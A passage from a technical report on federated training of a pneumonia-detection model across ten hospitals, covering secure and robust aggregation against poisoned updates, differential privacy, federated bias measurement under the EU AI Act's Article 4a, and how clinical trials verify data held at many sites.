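The servers create a secret multiplier that none of them knows, and each hospital multiplies its encrypted update by it. The servers subtract the encrypted updates from one another and decrypt only the differences. If the multiplier is 7, the difference between J's 3.0 and A's 1.0 appears as 14, and the difference between A's 1.0 and G's −20 appears as 147. The servers can then rank the hospitals and trim the extremes without learning any of the three updates.

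This preserves much of the site-by-site evidence, since the servers can see that G is 10.5 times as far from A as J is. It also reveals more than a sum would, because each round uses one multiplier for every parameter. The servers therefore see the whole pattern of differences between any two hospitals' updates, but not its scale. Kasyap and colleagues measured overhead and accuracy and did not try to rebuild images from these patterns.

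The way the servers check one another has a further weakness. Each site publishes a fingerprint of every parameter, calculated without a random number of the site's own. The security argument depends on nobody being able to work back from a fingerprint to the number behind it, which is a reasonable assumption for numbers from a huge range. But if the system rounds parameters to 16 bits, each has only 65,536 possible values, and an outsider could try them all.

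Kasyap and colleagues tested the system on everyday photographs with up to 40% of the sites malicious. They used one attack designed to defeat the trimmed mean and another that plants a backdoor. Accuracy stayed close to the 90% reached without an attack. With ten sites and 100,000 parameters, communication took 61 MB for the trimmed mean and 110 MB for Krum. A model with 10 million parameters might therefore need 6 to 11 GB per round, which hospitals could manage.

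Finding someone to run a second server may be harder. The company can't run both, and a single coordinator combined the updates in every project that Kuo and colleagues heard about in their interviews. A university or one of the larger hospitals might agree to run the second, but it could then stop the training by refusing to decrypt.

The system of Lesaignoux and colleagues proves that the coordinator applied its robust rule correctly, but it does not hide updates from the coordinator. The company would receive all ten in plain form, and only outside checkers would be kept from seeing them. Lesaignoux and colleagues leave secure aggregation aside because solving every problem at once was too much for one article. They also replaced the median and Krum with a simpler rule, because the median and Krum sort and compare values. A proof must take the same steps whatever the values are, or the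 steps would reveal something about the values.

Their design hides which updates the company rejected, even from the hospitals that sent them, so J could contribute to 60 rounds without finding out that the model contains nothing from its patients. One variant sets the threshold at the sites' average similarity. Lesaignoux and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the sites in two could exclude up to half of them when all are honest, and they describe an extra test for that situation in an appendix.

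### Groups and pairs of servers

The company could also learn the sums of small groups. Suppose the hospitals mask their updates in pairs:

| Pair | A, B | C, D | E, F | G, H | I, J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | −18.9 | 3.9 |

Either G or H has sent something strange. If the company changes the pairs in the next round and G and B are the odd pair out, it has found G. It finds J in the same way, but for a worse reason. If G sent 0.7, the first pair's sum would be 1.8 and the company would not notice.

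This fits well with bucketing, the method from Karimireddy and colleagues that averages updates in small groups before applying a robust rule, because the company would need only the group sums. But small groups protect each update less. In a group of two, only G's update hides H's, so if G gave its update to the company, the company could subtract it from the sum to get H's.

Splitting the work between two servers is another approach, but the details matter a great deal. Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues (2025), in *DSFL*, show how one dishonest site could break an earlier scheme called LSFL. There, each site adds random noise to its update for the first server and subtracts the same noise for the second. With the updates 5, 7 and 9 and noise of 30, 50 and 20:

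| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First server receives | 35 | 57 | 29 |
| Second server receives | −25 | −43 | −11 |
| Second server's score | −19.5 | −28.5 | −12.5 |

Adding everything up and dividing by six gives the true average, 7. To spot bad sites, the second server takes half of each number it received, subtracts the average, and sends the results to the first server as scores. If A tells the first server its other number, −25, the first server can halve it to get −12.5, then subtract A's score to get the average, 7. It can then reverse the calculation for every other site. C's score of −12.5 plus 7 is −5.5, so C's other number was −11, and the average of 29 and −11 is C's update, 9.

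DSFL uses proper secret sharing and scores participants in groups, with each participant gaining or losing credit according to how far its groups deviate. Herath and colleagues tested it with up to 30% of the participants bad, some sending random noise and others training on flipped labels. On one set of everyday pictures it reached 97.15% accuracy, while plain averaging fell to 9.39% under a moderate attack. The overhead was 55.9 milliseconds and 1,088 KB per round, among the lowest of the systems described here. Both servers still have to follow the protocol. J would also tend to lose credit, because the score is based on deviation.

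### Judging only the combined model

Assumpcao and Villas avoid examining updates altogether. In their system, called FPP, the coordinator judges each round by its result:

1. It sends the new shared model to a selection of sites, which test it on their own data and report their average error.
2. If the mean of these errors is more than 1.25 times the last accepted value, it discards the round and goes back to the last good model.
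3. It multiplies the reputation of every site that trained in the bad round by 0.85. After a good round it multiplies by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1.
4. It selects sites with a higher reputation more often.

An honest site that shares one bad round with an attacker recovers after one good round, since 0.85 × 1.2 is more than 1. The attacker keeps landing in bad rounds, so it gradually drops out of the selection. The method works with any form of secure aggregation and adds almost no overhead beyond the testing.

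Assumpcao and Villas tested it with 12 sites, artificial data and one attacker that sent either random noise or its update reversed. Under the noise attack, the method and the trimmed mean both still reached about 80% accuracy, while plain averaging failed completely. These attacks are crude, and a 25% increase in error is large. G's update of 0.7 would raise the error by much less than that.

Two features suit the ten hospitals badly. Reputations can distinguish the sites only if different sites train in different rounds. If all ten hospitals train every time, their reputations fall together. The sites also report their own errors. Suppose nine hospitals test the model and eight report an error of 0.40, the same as in the last good round. If G reports anything above 1.3, the mean passes 0.50 and the company discards a good round. With a few such reports, G could stall the training without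 tampering with its update.

### Noise that hides patients and faults

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, but the sum and the finished model can still reveal something about a patient. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. A training procedure $M$ has the property if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

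$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

The parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the protection. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, replacing one patient's record with a different one can make any result at most about 1.11 times as likely. To achieve this, the training program limits how much any one record can change the update, then adds noise in proportion to that limit.

The definition doesn't distinguish a patient from a fault. Suppose the company has a test for altered records that raises a false alarm 5% of the time on clean data. If $k$ records have changed, the test can detect it with a probability of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$ times 5%. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ over the whole training run, the limits are:

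| Altered records | Highest possible chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 20 | 37% |
| 30 or more | No limit |

No statistical test on the results can do better. The guarantee does not cover C's 400 wrong labels or a backdoor made of 250 images, but the noise can still make such faults harder to find. If every hospital added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to its update, the company could not tell G's 0.7 from an honest 1.0 in a single round. Over 60 rounds the noise in G's average would shrink to about 0.06 and the difference would show. With masking as well, the company would never see G's average.

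Federations can get a more accurate shared model by combining secure aggregation with added noise than by adding noise alone. When the company sees only the sum of the updates, the ten hospitals can share the noise needed to protect their patients, and each needs to add only 0.32 for a total of 1.0. If the company could see each update, every hospital would have to add 1.0 itself, which would put noise of 3.16 into the sum. But when the noise is shared, a hospital that secretly leaves out its part weakens the protection for all. The remaining noise does most harm to rare groups, such as J's patients, because few other records reinforce what the model learns from them.

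### Whether ten hospitals should hide their updates

Hiding updates is clearly right for phones, because users have no contract with the coordinator that would let anyone inspect their data, and examining a million updates one by one would show little about any of them.

The case for secure aggregation is less clear for the hospitals. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) describes cross-silo federations as groups of perhaps five to ten participants who trust each other more. It adds that when sites take many local steps, the coordinator sees only where the training began and ended, which helps to conceal the data. A confidentiality clause can forbid the company to attempt gradient inversion, and the company has a legal duty to find out about faults that may show only in separate updates.

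The argument for still hiding the hospitals' updates is that contracts don't stop hackers. A thief who copied the company's log would have every update from every round, and could later apply methods that don't exist yet. The reassuring results on image models also don't cover the kind of small medical network that the hospitals might choose.

The hospitals can partly settle this by experiment. Before the first round, they could run the known attacks on the pneumonia model using public X-rays, with the batch size and number of steps they intend to use. Valadi and colleagues recommend judging the risk case by case and have published their attack code. If the attacks recover no recognisable images, letting a few named people see the updates seems the better choice for a federation of ten, since hiding them would deprive the company of a great deal of evidence to prevent a leak that it could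 not produce itself. If the attacks succeed, the hospitals should change the model or hide the updates.

If the hospitals hide their updates, they can still keep the evidence for an inspector. Each hospital commits to its update before masking it and stores the original. The kind of commitment that Armadillo uses can be added together, so commitments to 5, 7 and 9 give a valid commitment to 21. The company can check the combined commitment against the sum it received if the hospitals also reveal the total of their secret random numbers. If the model later misses pneumonia in some group of patients, a notified body can ask all ten hospitals to open their updates, and G can't substitute a less suspicious one. This would not protect the rounds already run, and the inspector would still need the X-rays to tell G's altered records from J's unusual patients.

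## Examining bias without pooling records

A federation that hides every model update can still check whether its model performs worse for some patients than others, because the comparison needs only a few counts from each hospital. The AI Act requires an examination for bias but does not define bias, which covers several problems that call for different checks.

### Three faults under one word

Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, notes that "bias" in the Act could mean a calculation error, a dataset with too many men, or a user base in which some ethnic groups are scarce. For the pneumonia model, three faults matter most:

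| Fault | Example | How the company could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in the data | C's staff overlook pneumonia in children more often than in adults | Have a second radiologist read a sample, and compare the errors by age |
| Unequal performance | The model misses more cases in one group | Compare detection rates |
| Under-representation | Few of the images show children | Count the images |

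Each can occur without the others. A model trained on few children's X-rays may still read them well if they look enough like adults' X-rays. A test of performance can miss biased labels altogether. Suppose that 100 children at C have pneumonia, that C's staff label only 80 of them correctly, and that the model learns to miss the same 20. If it flags 72 of the other 80, a test against C's labels gives a detection rate of 90%, perhaps the same as for adults, but the true rate is 72%.

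Article 10 also separates examining bias from mitigating it. An examination produces a finding, such as a gap between two groups and possibly its cause. Mitigation changes the data, the training or the way the hospitals use the model's output, and a company can do this without first looking for bias.

### A gap that no hospital can see

Suppose A and J each test the model on 1,000 patients with pneumonia. The patients belong to two groups, and most of group 2 live near J.

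| | Group 1: cases found | Group 2: cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 810 of 900 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Hospital J | 60 of 100 (60%) | 540 of 900 (60%) |
| Both | 870 of 1,000 (87%) | 630 of 1,000 (63%) |

The model misses 370 of the 1,000 patients in group 2 and only 130 in group 1, yet both hospitals could truthfully report that it treats the two groups alike.

*FedFACT* (2025), a method for adjusting federated models, distinguishes global fairness, which concerns the gap between groups across all sites' data, from local fairness, which concerns the gap at each site. Here the local gaps are zero and the global gap is 24 points, but the opposite can also happen. If the model finds 90% of group 1 and 70% of group 2 at one hospital, and the reverse at another of the same size and mix, the global gap is zero but each hospital has a 20-point gap. The company therefore needs to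 check both the global and local gaps.

Correcting bias at each hospital separately can leave much of the overall gap between patient groups in place. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees*, the paper on CryptoFair-FL, measured this on intensive care records split among 30 simulated hospitals. The model predicted death at rates that differed by 23.1 percentage points between white and non-white patients. When each hospital corrected its own gap, the overall difference fell to 14.2 points. When the correction used totals from all the hospitals, the difference fell to 3.1 points.

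To see the gap between A and J, the company needs four numbers from each hospital: the cases found and the cases missed in each group. Adding these up across the hospitals gives the bottom row of the table.

The company cannot tell from the totals that the cause is J's older scanners. If it lowered the model's threshold for flagging group 2, A would get more false alarms among patients whom the model already serves well, and J's patients in group 1 would get no help. The company should also ask each hospital for its overall detection rate. The rates, 90% at A and 60% at J, would show that the problem is at J without disclosing anything about either group.

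### Adding up the counts in private

A hospital may not want to disclose even four counts. If it has only one patient in some group, the counts show whether the model missed that person. Masks that cancel out in the total would hide each hospital's counts, as they do with updates, but the total could still reveal information about a patient, so systems for this purpose also add random noise.

*PrivFairFL* (Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues, 2022) is an early design intended for phones. Each participant splits its count into random pieces and sends each piece to a different server. Suppose the servers keep only remainders after dividing by 1,000. A splits its 90 into 412, 305 and 373, which add up to 1,090, and J splits its 540 into 220, 700 and 620. The three servers add the pieces they hold and get 632, 5 and 993. These add up to 1,630, which leaves 630, the number of cases found in group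 2. Each server sees only random numbers. The servers also generate the noise together, so that none of them knows it, and add it before they publish the total.

Pentyala and colleagues used such totals to reduce bias, either by giving more weight to training records from rare combinations of group and label or by choosing a separate threshold for each group. Weighting worked better on a very unbalanced dataset, and separate thresholds worked better on a nearly balanced one. The noise sometimes reduced the bias and sometimes made it worse.

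CryptoFair-FL is a 2026 design for institutions:

1. Each hospital counts how many patients in each group the model flagged and did not flag, and adds noise to each count.
2. It encrypts the counts in a way that lets anyone add them up without decrypting them.
3. The coordinator adds the encrypted counts.
4. An agreed number of hospitals cooperate to decrypt the totals.
5. The coordinator calculates the gap.

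Comparing how often a diagnostic model flags each group is a poor test of bias, because a group with more pneumonia should get more flags. If the hospitals count only patients who have the disease, the same steps give each group's detection rate.

Encrypting everything in the most obvious way took 15 minutes with ten participants and 25 hours with 100. One check took 13 seconds with ten and 187 seconds with 100, so time is no longer an obstacle for ten hospitals.

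The noise is a bigger difficulty. At the privacy level that the paper uses, $\varepsilon = 0.5$, each hospital's noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8 patients. With ten hospitals, each total is then typically off by about 9. The table shows what that does to the measured gap if group 1 has 1,000 cases and the true rates are 87% and 63%:

| Cases in group 2 | Uncertainty from the luck of the sample | Uncertainty from the noise |
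|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 6.6 points |
| 30 | 8.9 points | 22 points |

The 24-point gap is unmistakable with 1,000 cases, but noise could hide it with 30. The paper's formula for the error accounts for the size of the smaller group but not the number of sites, although every site adds noise. With 100 hospitals, the noise in each total would be about three times as large as with ten.

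The older design is more accurate because its servers add noise once to each total. The error for a group of 100 would be about 2 points instead of 6.6. But the hospitals have to find several servers that will not combine the data they hold.

The company also has to limit how many checks it runs, because each published result weakens the privacy protection. In the CryptoFair-FL tests, an attacker who used the published fairness figures to guess protected attributes was right 81% of the time without added noise and did no better than chance with it.

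### What the counts miss

Better cryptography cannot make private bias measurements reliable for very small groups. *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (2026) shows that changing one record can move the measured gap by up to 2 divided by the size of the smaller group. That is 0.2 percentage points for a group of 1,000 and 6.7 for a group of 30. Noise added to hide one patient's record must be large enough to mask a change of that size. The company could wait for more cases, merge groups where there is a medical reason to do so, or pay for a test set with more patients from the small group.

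Counting is also impossible if the hospitals never recorded the attribute. They all know their patients' ages, but some may have no record of ethnicity. A postcode can stand in for ethnicity, but van Bekkum explains that a developer needs real ethnicity data to check how well this works. In a Dutch audit of a system for detecting student grant fraud, the auditors lacked such data and tested for bias against groups that discrimination law does not protect.

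Hospitals that do record ethnicity may define it differently. Van Bekkum notes that its meaning varies between countries, and that scholars disagree about whether people should classify themselves or be assigned to a fixed list of categories. Suppose J defines group 2 more narrowly, which moves half of its group 2 patients into group 1. The detection rates become 79% and 65%, so the gap shrinks from 24 points to 13 although the model has not changed. The company should set the definitions before the first count, as it would a labelling protocol.

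A dishonest hospital can send false counts. CryptoFair-FL makes each site prove that its counts lie between zero and its number of records, but false counts within that range still pass. If G invented 1,000 cases in group 2 and claimed that the model found them all, the group's rate would rise to 81.5% and the gap would fall to 5.5 points. G has 5,000 images, so its proof would be valid. Signed records from protected hardware would prevent this unless G altered its records first.

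Totals also make it harder to trace a fault to one hospital. In *Fairis* (2026), a defence against sites that deliberately make a model unfair, each site reveals a fairness score to the coordinator, which can then rank the sites by bias without seeing their group statistics. However, if the score measured only the gap within each hospital, A and J would tie at zero.

### Sensitive data under Article 4a

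The company can compare age groups and sexes without special permission for those attributes, though a diagnosis is itself sensitive and the hospitals need a legal basis for using it. Ethnicity, religion, disability and sexual orientation are harder, because the GDPR in principle prohibits processing data about them. Article 4a, the AI Act's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, provides an exception that stood in Article 10(5) until July 2026. A provider of a high-risk system may process such data as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, if it meets six conditions:

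- (a) other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively;
- (b) technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes;
- (c) only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it;
- (d) no other party receives the data or has access to them;
- (e) the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends;
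- (f) its records explain why it needed the data.

Condition (d) could be an argument for federated examination. The ethnicity records stay on each hospital's server, where a program counts them and releases only noisy totals. A pooled examination would require ten hospitals to send their patients' ethnicity to the company. The strict necessity test also supports the federated approach. Van Bekkum explains, from the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, that a measure passes only if no less intrusive one would serve the purpose. If totals are enough to find the gap, the company can hardly justify copying the records.

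The same condition could also block the company, which is allowed to process the data under the exception in paragraph 1 but doesn't have them. If the hospital sends the records, an authority could say that another party has received them. The hospital may not be allowed to sort its patients by ethnicity for the company's purposes, because the exception in that paragraph is for providers and a hospital that only returns updates is not one. On this reading nobody can carry out the examination, at least before the product is on sale. Paragraph 2 extends the exception to deployers, so a hospital that uses the finished model could then compare its own detection rates.

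The reading that permits federated counting seems better, because the AI Act requires the examination and the other reading would make it impossible for most federations. Relying on this reading still needs some legal care. The hospital could act as the company's processor, so that the provider's processing takes place inside the hospital. The GDPR does not treat a processor as a third party, but Article 4a uses the term "other parties" without defining it, so a processor might still count as one. The arrangement would also make the company a controller.

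Van Bekkum, writing about the old Article 10(5), which had the same condition, concluded that a provider could not build a data-sharing platform but could apparently still receive anonymised data from a body that had collected them lawfully, such as a statistics office. Totals from ten hospitals resemble such data if no count is small enough to identify someone, so the noise has a legal use as well as a technical one.

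The condition is harder for outside inspectors to meet. An assessor who logs in to a hospital's viewer and sees each patient's ethnicity next to the X-ray is plainly another party. It would be safer for the assessor to supply a counting program and check that the hospital ran it.

Van Bekkum also read the old exception as covering bias in the datasets but not bias encoded in the model. A detection rate describes the model, so the company would have to argue that it tests the model to learn about the data. That argument is reasonable in J's case, since a rate of 60% suggests that the training data contain too few images from older scanners.

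In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), written while the amendment was still a proposal, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported extending the exception to more systems and to deployers. They accepted that undetected bias may do wider harm than the processing itself. But the proposal had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary", and they asked for the stricter wording to be restored. They also wanted the exception for lower-risk systems to apply only where the likely harm was serious enough, and warned that the draft did not make clear whether providers of those systems had a duty to look for bias.

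The final text restores the strict necessity requirement for everyone, and states that the extension to other systems does not oblige anyone to examine them. The opinion does not discuss condition (d), so the authorities have yet to say how it applies to a federation. Their view will matter because the EDPB and EDPS expect data protection authorities to lead the supervision of processing under Article 4a.

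### Training for the worst-served site

Given these difficulties, a method that needs no sensitive data is attractive. Bürgler suggests agnostic federated learning as one way to meet Article 10. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, began from the observation that federated averaging weights each site by its number of records, as if future users would come from the sites in those proportions. They had no reason to expect this, so they trained the model to do well on any mixture of the sites' data:

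$$\min_{w}\; \max_{\lambda}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k F_k(w)$$

$F_k(w)$ is again the average error of model $w$ on site $k$'s data. The weights $\lambda_k$ are zero or more and add up to one. A weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the site with the largest error, so the method in effect minimises the largest error at any site. In each step, the coordinator adjusts the model to reduce the error under the current weights, then shifts weight towards the sites where the error is high.

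Mohri and colleagues show the effect with an example that can be adapted to two hospitals of equal size whose X-rays look identical to the model. At the first, every patient has pneumonia. At the second, half do. Ordinary training leads the model to give every patient a 75% chance of pneumonia, which produces an error (cross-entropy) of 0.29 at the first hospital and 0.84 at the second. Agnostic training leads it to give every patient a 50% chance, with an error of 0.69 at both. This reduces the error at the second hospital but increases it by more at the first. Extra data would not change either result.

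In the example with A and J, agnostic training would put more weight on J. If J's detection rate rose from 60% to 75% and A's fell from 90% to 87%, the gap between the groups would shrink from 24 points to about 10. The company would have narrowed the gap without knowing that the groups existed, so it could not tell an authority whether any gap remained.

The method mitigates bias without examining it. Mohri and colleagues state that it reduces only bias that the training procedure adds, not bias in the training data. It may even favour bad data, because C's wrong labels keep C's error high, so the coordinator would give C more weight and train the model harder on those labels. G could gain weight by reporting a high error. Mohri and colleagues add a penalty for moving the weights far from the sites' shares of the records, because results from small sites are less reliable. The penalty would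 also limit how much weight G could gain.

The final weights do give a clue, since they show the sites where the model performs worst. If the company investigated C, G and J, it would find a different cause at each. It could also apply the method to groups of patients instead of hospitals, but it would then need to know each patient's group, which raises the Article 4a issue again. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) addresses the same unknown mixture of sites and aims to reduce communication.

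### Rejecting outliers and keeping minorities

Agnostic training gives more weight to a site on which the model does badly, while robust aggregation reduces the influence of a site whose updates look unusual. J fits both descriptions, so the two methods have opposite effects on its influence. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that defences for privacy and robustness can harm under-represented groups more than others.

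In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) measured which members lose accuracy when a federation defends against malicious participants. The study covered three medical federations of four to six hospitals, regions or centres, using real differences between them. The heart disease federation had four hospitals, and the skin lesion federation had six centres. The table gives percentage accuracy with no attack.

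| Rule | Heart: average | Heart: worst-served hospital | Skin: average | Skin: worst-served centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, equal weights | 70.9 | 66.6 | 49.6 | 43.8 |
| Median, equal weights | 72.8 | 69.8 | 44.3 | 37.1 |
| Centred clipping, equal weights | 73.4 | 70.7 | 49.4 | 43.5 |
| Plain mean, weighted by size | 74.3 | 63.0 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Median, weighted by size | 73.8 | 58.8 | 48.9 | 33.5 |

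In the heart federation, the robust aggregation rules discounted the Swiss hospital, which had 30 training patients and the most unusual updates. When all hospitals had equal weight, it had between 49% and 66% of the influence of an average hospital. When the median was weighted by hospital size, it had no influence, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital fell to 58.8%.

Discounting an unusual hospital did not always reduce accuracy. The equally weighted median gave the Swiss hospital half its normal influence, yet accuracy improved on average and at the worst-served hospital. In the skin federation, the median mostly discounted the largest centre, whose updates were the most distant, and accuracy fell on both measures. So the company cannot tell from a hospital's size whether a rule will discount it or which hospitals will lose accuracy. Centred clipping barely reduced accuracy in either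 federation.

Malkani also tested a discreet attack, in which one hospital sends values one standard deviation from the honest average. In the heart federation, the worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points under the median and 0.3 under the plain mean. A defence can therefore make a minority more vulnerable to the careful attacker it is meant to stop. These results come from simple models and compare hospitals rather than groups of patients. They apply to group 2 only because most of its members go to one hospital.

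Excluding a hospital can be much worse for its patients. When Malkani trained without one hospital and tested the model on that hospital's patients, accuracy fell by as much as 34.4 points in the heart federation and 42 in the skin federation. Suppose a trimmed mean drops J's updates, and the detection rate falls from 60% to 50% at J and rises from 90% to 91% at A. The rate for group 1 stays at 87%, the rate for group 2 falls from 63% to 54%, and the gap between the groups widens to 33 points.

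Training can also discount unusual records instead of unusual sites. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) combines this with training for the worst case. Its test used US income records divided by race into three sites of 29,249, 3,269 and 1,670 people. The method was the most accurate for every group, and it narrowed the gap that ordinary training left for the smallest group. With J, it would be hard to choose a limit that excludes G's altered images but keeps J's poor scans, since both may look like outliers.

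Article 10(3) lets the company rely on the ten datasets in combination, but it also has to be careful about what it claims. It could truthfully state that 5% of the training images came from older scanners even if its robust rule had given J's updates no influence. The Swiss hospital held 6.2% of the heart federation's records, but the model learned nothing from them under the weighted median. An authority should therefore ask how much J influenced the model as well as what share of the images it held.

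## How clinical trials verify data held at many sites

Most of the evidence described so far comes from the hospitals themselves, as counts, updates and signed records. Companies that test medicines have faced the same problem for decades, because a large trial spreads its patients over dozens of hospitals and the company never holds their medical files. They have usually sent someone to each hospital to compare its reports with the original records. These visits are expensive, so trial organisers have also studied how many of them statistical checks can replace. The methods may not suit training data, but the organisers have tested them at real hospitals, sometimes in randomised experiments.

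### Who checks what

Suppose that the ten hospitals also take part in a trial of a new antibiotic for pneumonia, with 200 patients each.

| Role or document | In the antibiotic trial |
|---|---|
| Sponsor | The organisation that answers for the trial, here the antibiotic's maker |
| Site | Each hospital, where a doctor called the investigator is in charge |
| Source record | The place where someone first wrote a fact down, such as a nurse's chart or a laboratory printout |
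| Case report form | The form, now usually electronic, on which the hospital sends selected facts to the sponsor |
| Monitor | A person who checks the hospital's work for the sponsor |
| Inspector | An official of the medicines regulator, who can check the hospital and the sponsor |

The sponsor analyses the case report forms, which may contain mistyped or invented values. Neither fault is obvious from a single form.

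Source data verification is the comparison of the form with the source record. For one patient at C, it goes roughly like this:

1. The monitor takes the patient's case report form and a list of the values to check, such as the temperature on day 3.
2. The monitor looks for each value in the source record.
3. The monitor notes whether the two match, whether they differ, or whether the source record has no such value.
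4. For each discrepancy, the monitor sends the hospital a query.
5. The hospital corrects the form or explains the difference, and the database keeps a log of the change.

The monitor will find the error if a nurse wrote 38.9 on the chart and somebody typed 39.8 into the form, but not if the nurse misread the thermometer, because the chart and the form will then agree.

Monitors may also review processes beyond data entry. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on writing trial protocols, lists consent, eligibility, treatment and the reporting of harm among them.

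All this requires permission to read medical files. ICH E6, the guideline on good clinical practice that regulators and drug companies agreed through an international council, requires the consent form to explain that monitors, auditors and inspectors will have access to the patient's original records, and that the patient permits this by signing. The sponsor must also get the hospital's agreement. *Randomized adaptive assessment of post COVID syndrome treatments (RAPID)*, the protocol of a German trial, has a typical clause requiring the investigator to give the monitor access to all relevant source documents. Every entry on the case report form must be traceable to one of them.

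### Reading the files from elsewhere

A monitor who can log in to a hospital's records can check trial data against them remotely. Mealer, Kittelson and colleagues (2013), in *Remote Source Document Verification in Two National Clinical Trials Networks*, tested this at five American hospitals, four in a network for adults with acute lung injury and one in a network for children with liver disease. They randomly assigned 32 patients either to a remote check, followed by a visit for anything the monitor could not find, or to an ordinary on-site check.

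The remote monitor found all but 14 of 2,965 values in the adult network and all 198 in the children's network. In the adult network, remote checking took 0.50 minutes per value and on-site checking took 0.39, though the difference could be due to chance. These times cover finding and comparing values, but not the travel that remote checking saves.

Arranging access was harder than using it. The five hospitals all had different record systems, and all wanted security agreements. Four also wanted the contract that US privacy law requires for outsiders who handle patient data. Four of the five could restrict the monitor to the study's patients, but at the fifth, the monitor could presumably have opened other patients' files.

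In the adult network, about one value in ten differed from the source record, whichever way the monitor checked. This rate does not show whether the differences affected the results, so it may be a weaker argument for checking everything than it seems.

### The move away from checking every value

For a long time, many sponsors checked every value. *Making a distinction between data cleaning and central monitoring in clinical trials* (Love, Yorke-Edwards and colleagues, 2021) describes how monitors at first checked each one against hospital notes. Trials with less money checked a sample of patients or only the critical values. Some then began to review the central database first and visit a hospital only if something looked wrong.

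The 2016 revision of the guideline, ICH E6(R2), made this official. According to the text quoted in *Monitoring in practice*, a survey of British trial units, sponsors should develop "a systematic, prioritized, risk-based approach to monitoring clinical trials". They may choose site visits, a mixture of visits and central checks or, where they can justify it, central checks alone. The 2025 revision, R3, also ties the amount of monitoring to the risks to patients and to the reliability of the results, and it allows monitors to check only samples of the reported values against the source records.

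Beever and Swaby (2019) surveyed British trial units for *An evaluation of risk-based monitoring in pragmatic trials*. Of the 23 units that replied, 22 matched their monitoring of drug trials to the level of risk, but only four always reviewed afterwards whether their approach had worked.

The argument against checking everything is that it costs a lot and changes very little. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) cites several studies that support this, including one by Sheetz and colleagues (2014). The I-SPY COVID trial has since produced unusually detailed figures, because its organisers first went without source data verification and then had to do it.

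I-SPY COVID tested 11 treatments on 1,111 patients with severe COVID-19 in the United States. Monitors could not visit during the pandemic, so the organisers concentrated on getting the data right at entry. Hospital staff filled in a short checklist for every patient every day, software copied laboratory results from the medical records at some hospitals, and a committee that included intensive care doctors met weekly to go through deaths and serious events. After the treatment arms had closed, a federal funder asked for traditional checks as well. Abbasi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification*, report what the monitors found in the files of 333 patients:

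| What the monitors checked | What changed |
|---|---|
| 340,532 values | 1,234 of them (0.36%) |
| Whether each patient died or recovered | Nothing |
| Day of recovery | Nine patients, by one to seven days |
| Adverse events (harm during treatment) | 11 new reports, nine of them about events already recorded elsewhere in the database |
| Conclusions about the treatments | Nothing |

The exercise took about 61,000 hours and cost $6.1 million, or nearly $5,000 for each corrected value.

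These figures probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. The hospitals and monitors chose which patients to check, and the hospitals had a reason to pick tidy files. The trial was also designed to detect large benefits. It stopped ten treatments because they were unlikely to show one, and moving nine recovery dates by a few days could hardly have reversed those decisions. The same corrections might matter in a trial with a close result. Many of the people who reported that the method succeeded had also designed or run the trial.

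Even so, 0.36% is far below the one in ten that Mealer and colleagues found. Part of the gap may exist because Mealer and colleagues counted every difference, while Abbasi and colleagues counted values that somebody changed. The daily checklist and the automatic copying may also explain part of it. At hospitals that adopted the copying software, the error rate fell from 0.37% before adoption to 0.29% after.

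### Experiments on monitoring itself

Unlike I-SPY COVID, the ADAMON study had a comparison group. It randomly assigned 213 sites from 11 academic trials to one of two monitoring regimes (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017, *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*).

Monitors under the extensive regime compared every value for every patient with the source record. Under the lighter regime, the checks depended on the trial's risk. In a trial of intermediate risk, monitors confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, and compared key data for at least 20% of patients, or at least 50% if the site had noticeable problems. They also checked one patient per site completely to catch systematic errors. In a low-risk trial, they visited each site once.

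Independent auditors then reviewed the files of 1,618 patients without knowing which monitoring regime each site had been under. They looked for major breaches in five areas: consent, eligibility, treatment, measurement of results and reporting of serious harm. They found at least one major breach for 64% of patients under extensive monitoring and 59% under the lighter regime.

Brosteanu and colleagues decided beforehand to accept the lighter monitoring only if they could rule out its raising the odds of a major breach by a factor of more than about 1.8. After adjusting for differences between trials and sites, they estimated that it changed the odds by a factor of 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.39). Extensive monitoring took 2.1 times as many visits and 2.7 times as much time on site.

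Neither regime worked well. Brosteanu and colleagues had expected breaches in 5% to 10% of patients but found them in 62%. They saw no sign that either regime prevented breaches, and they blame complicated or needlessly specific protocols. The study left out high-risk trials, where the two regimes would have been almost the same, and it does not show that a sponsor can drop visits altogether.

Extensive monitoring did better on one measure. The auditors found 290 serious adverse events that sites had reported late or not at all. Of these, 31% at lightly monitored sites had never been reported, compared with 18% at extensively monitored sites. Frequent visits seem to have led sites to report some events late that they would otherwise never have reported.

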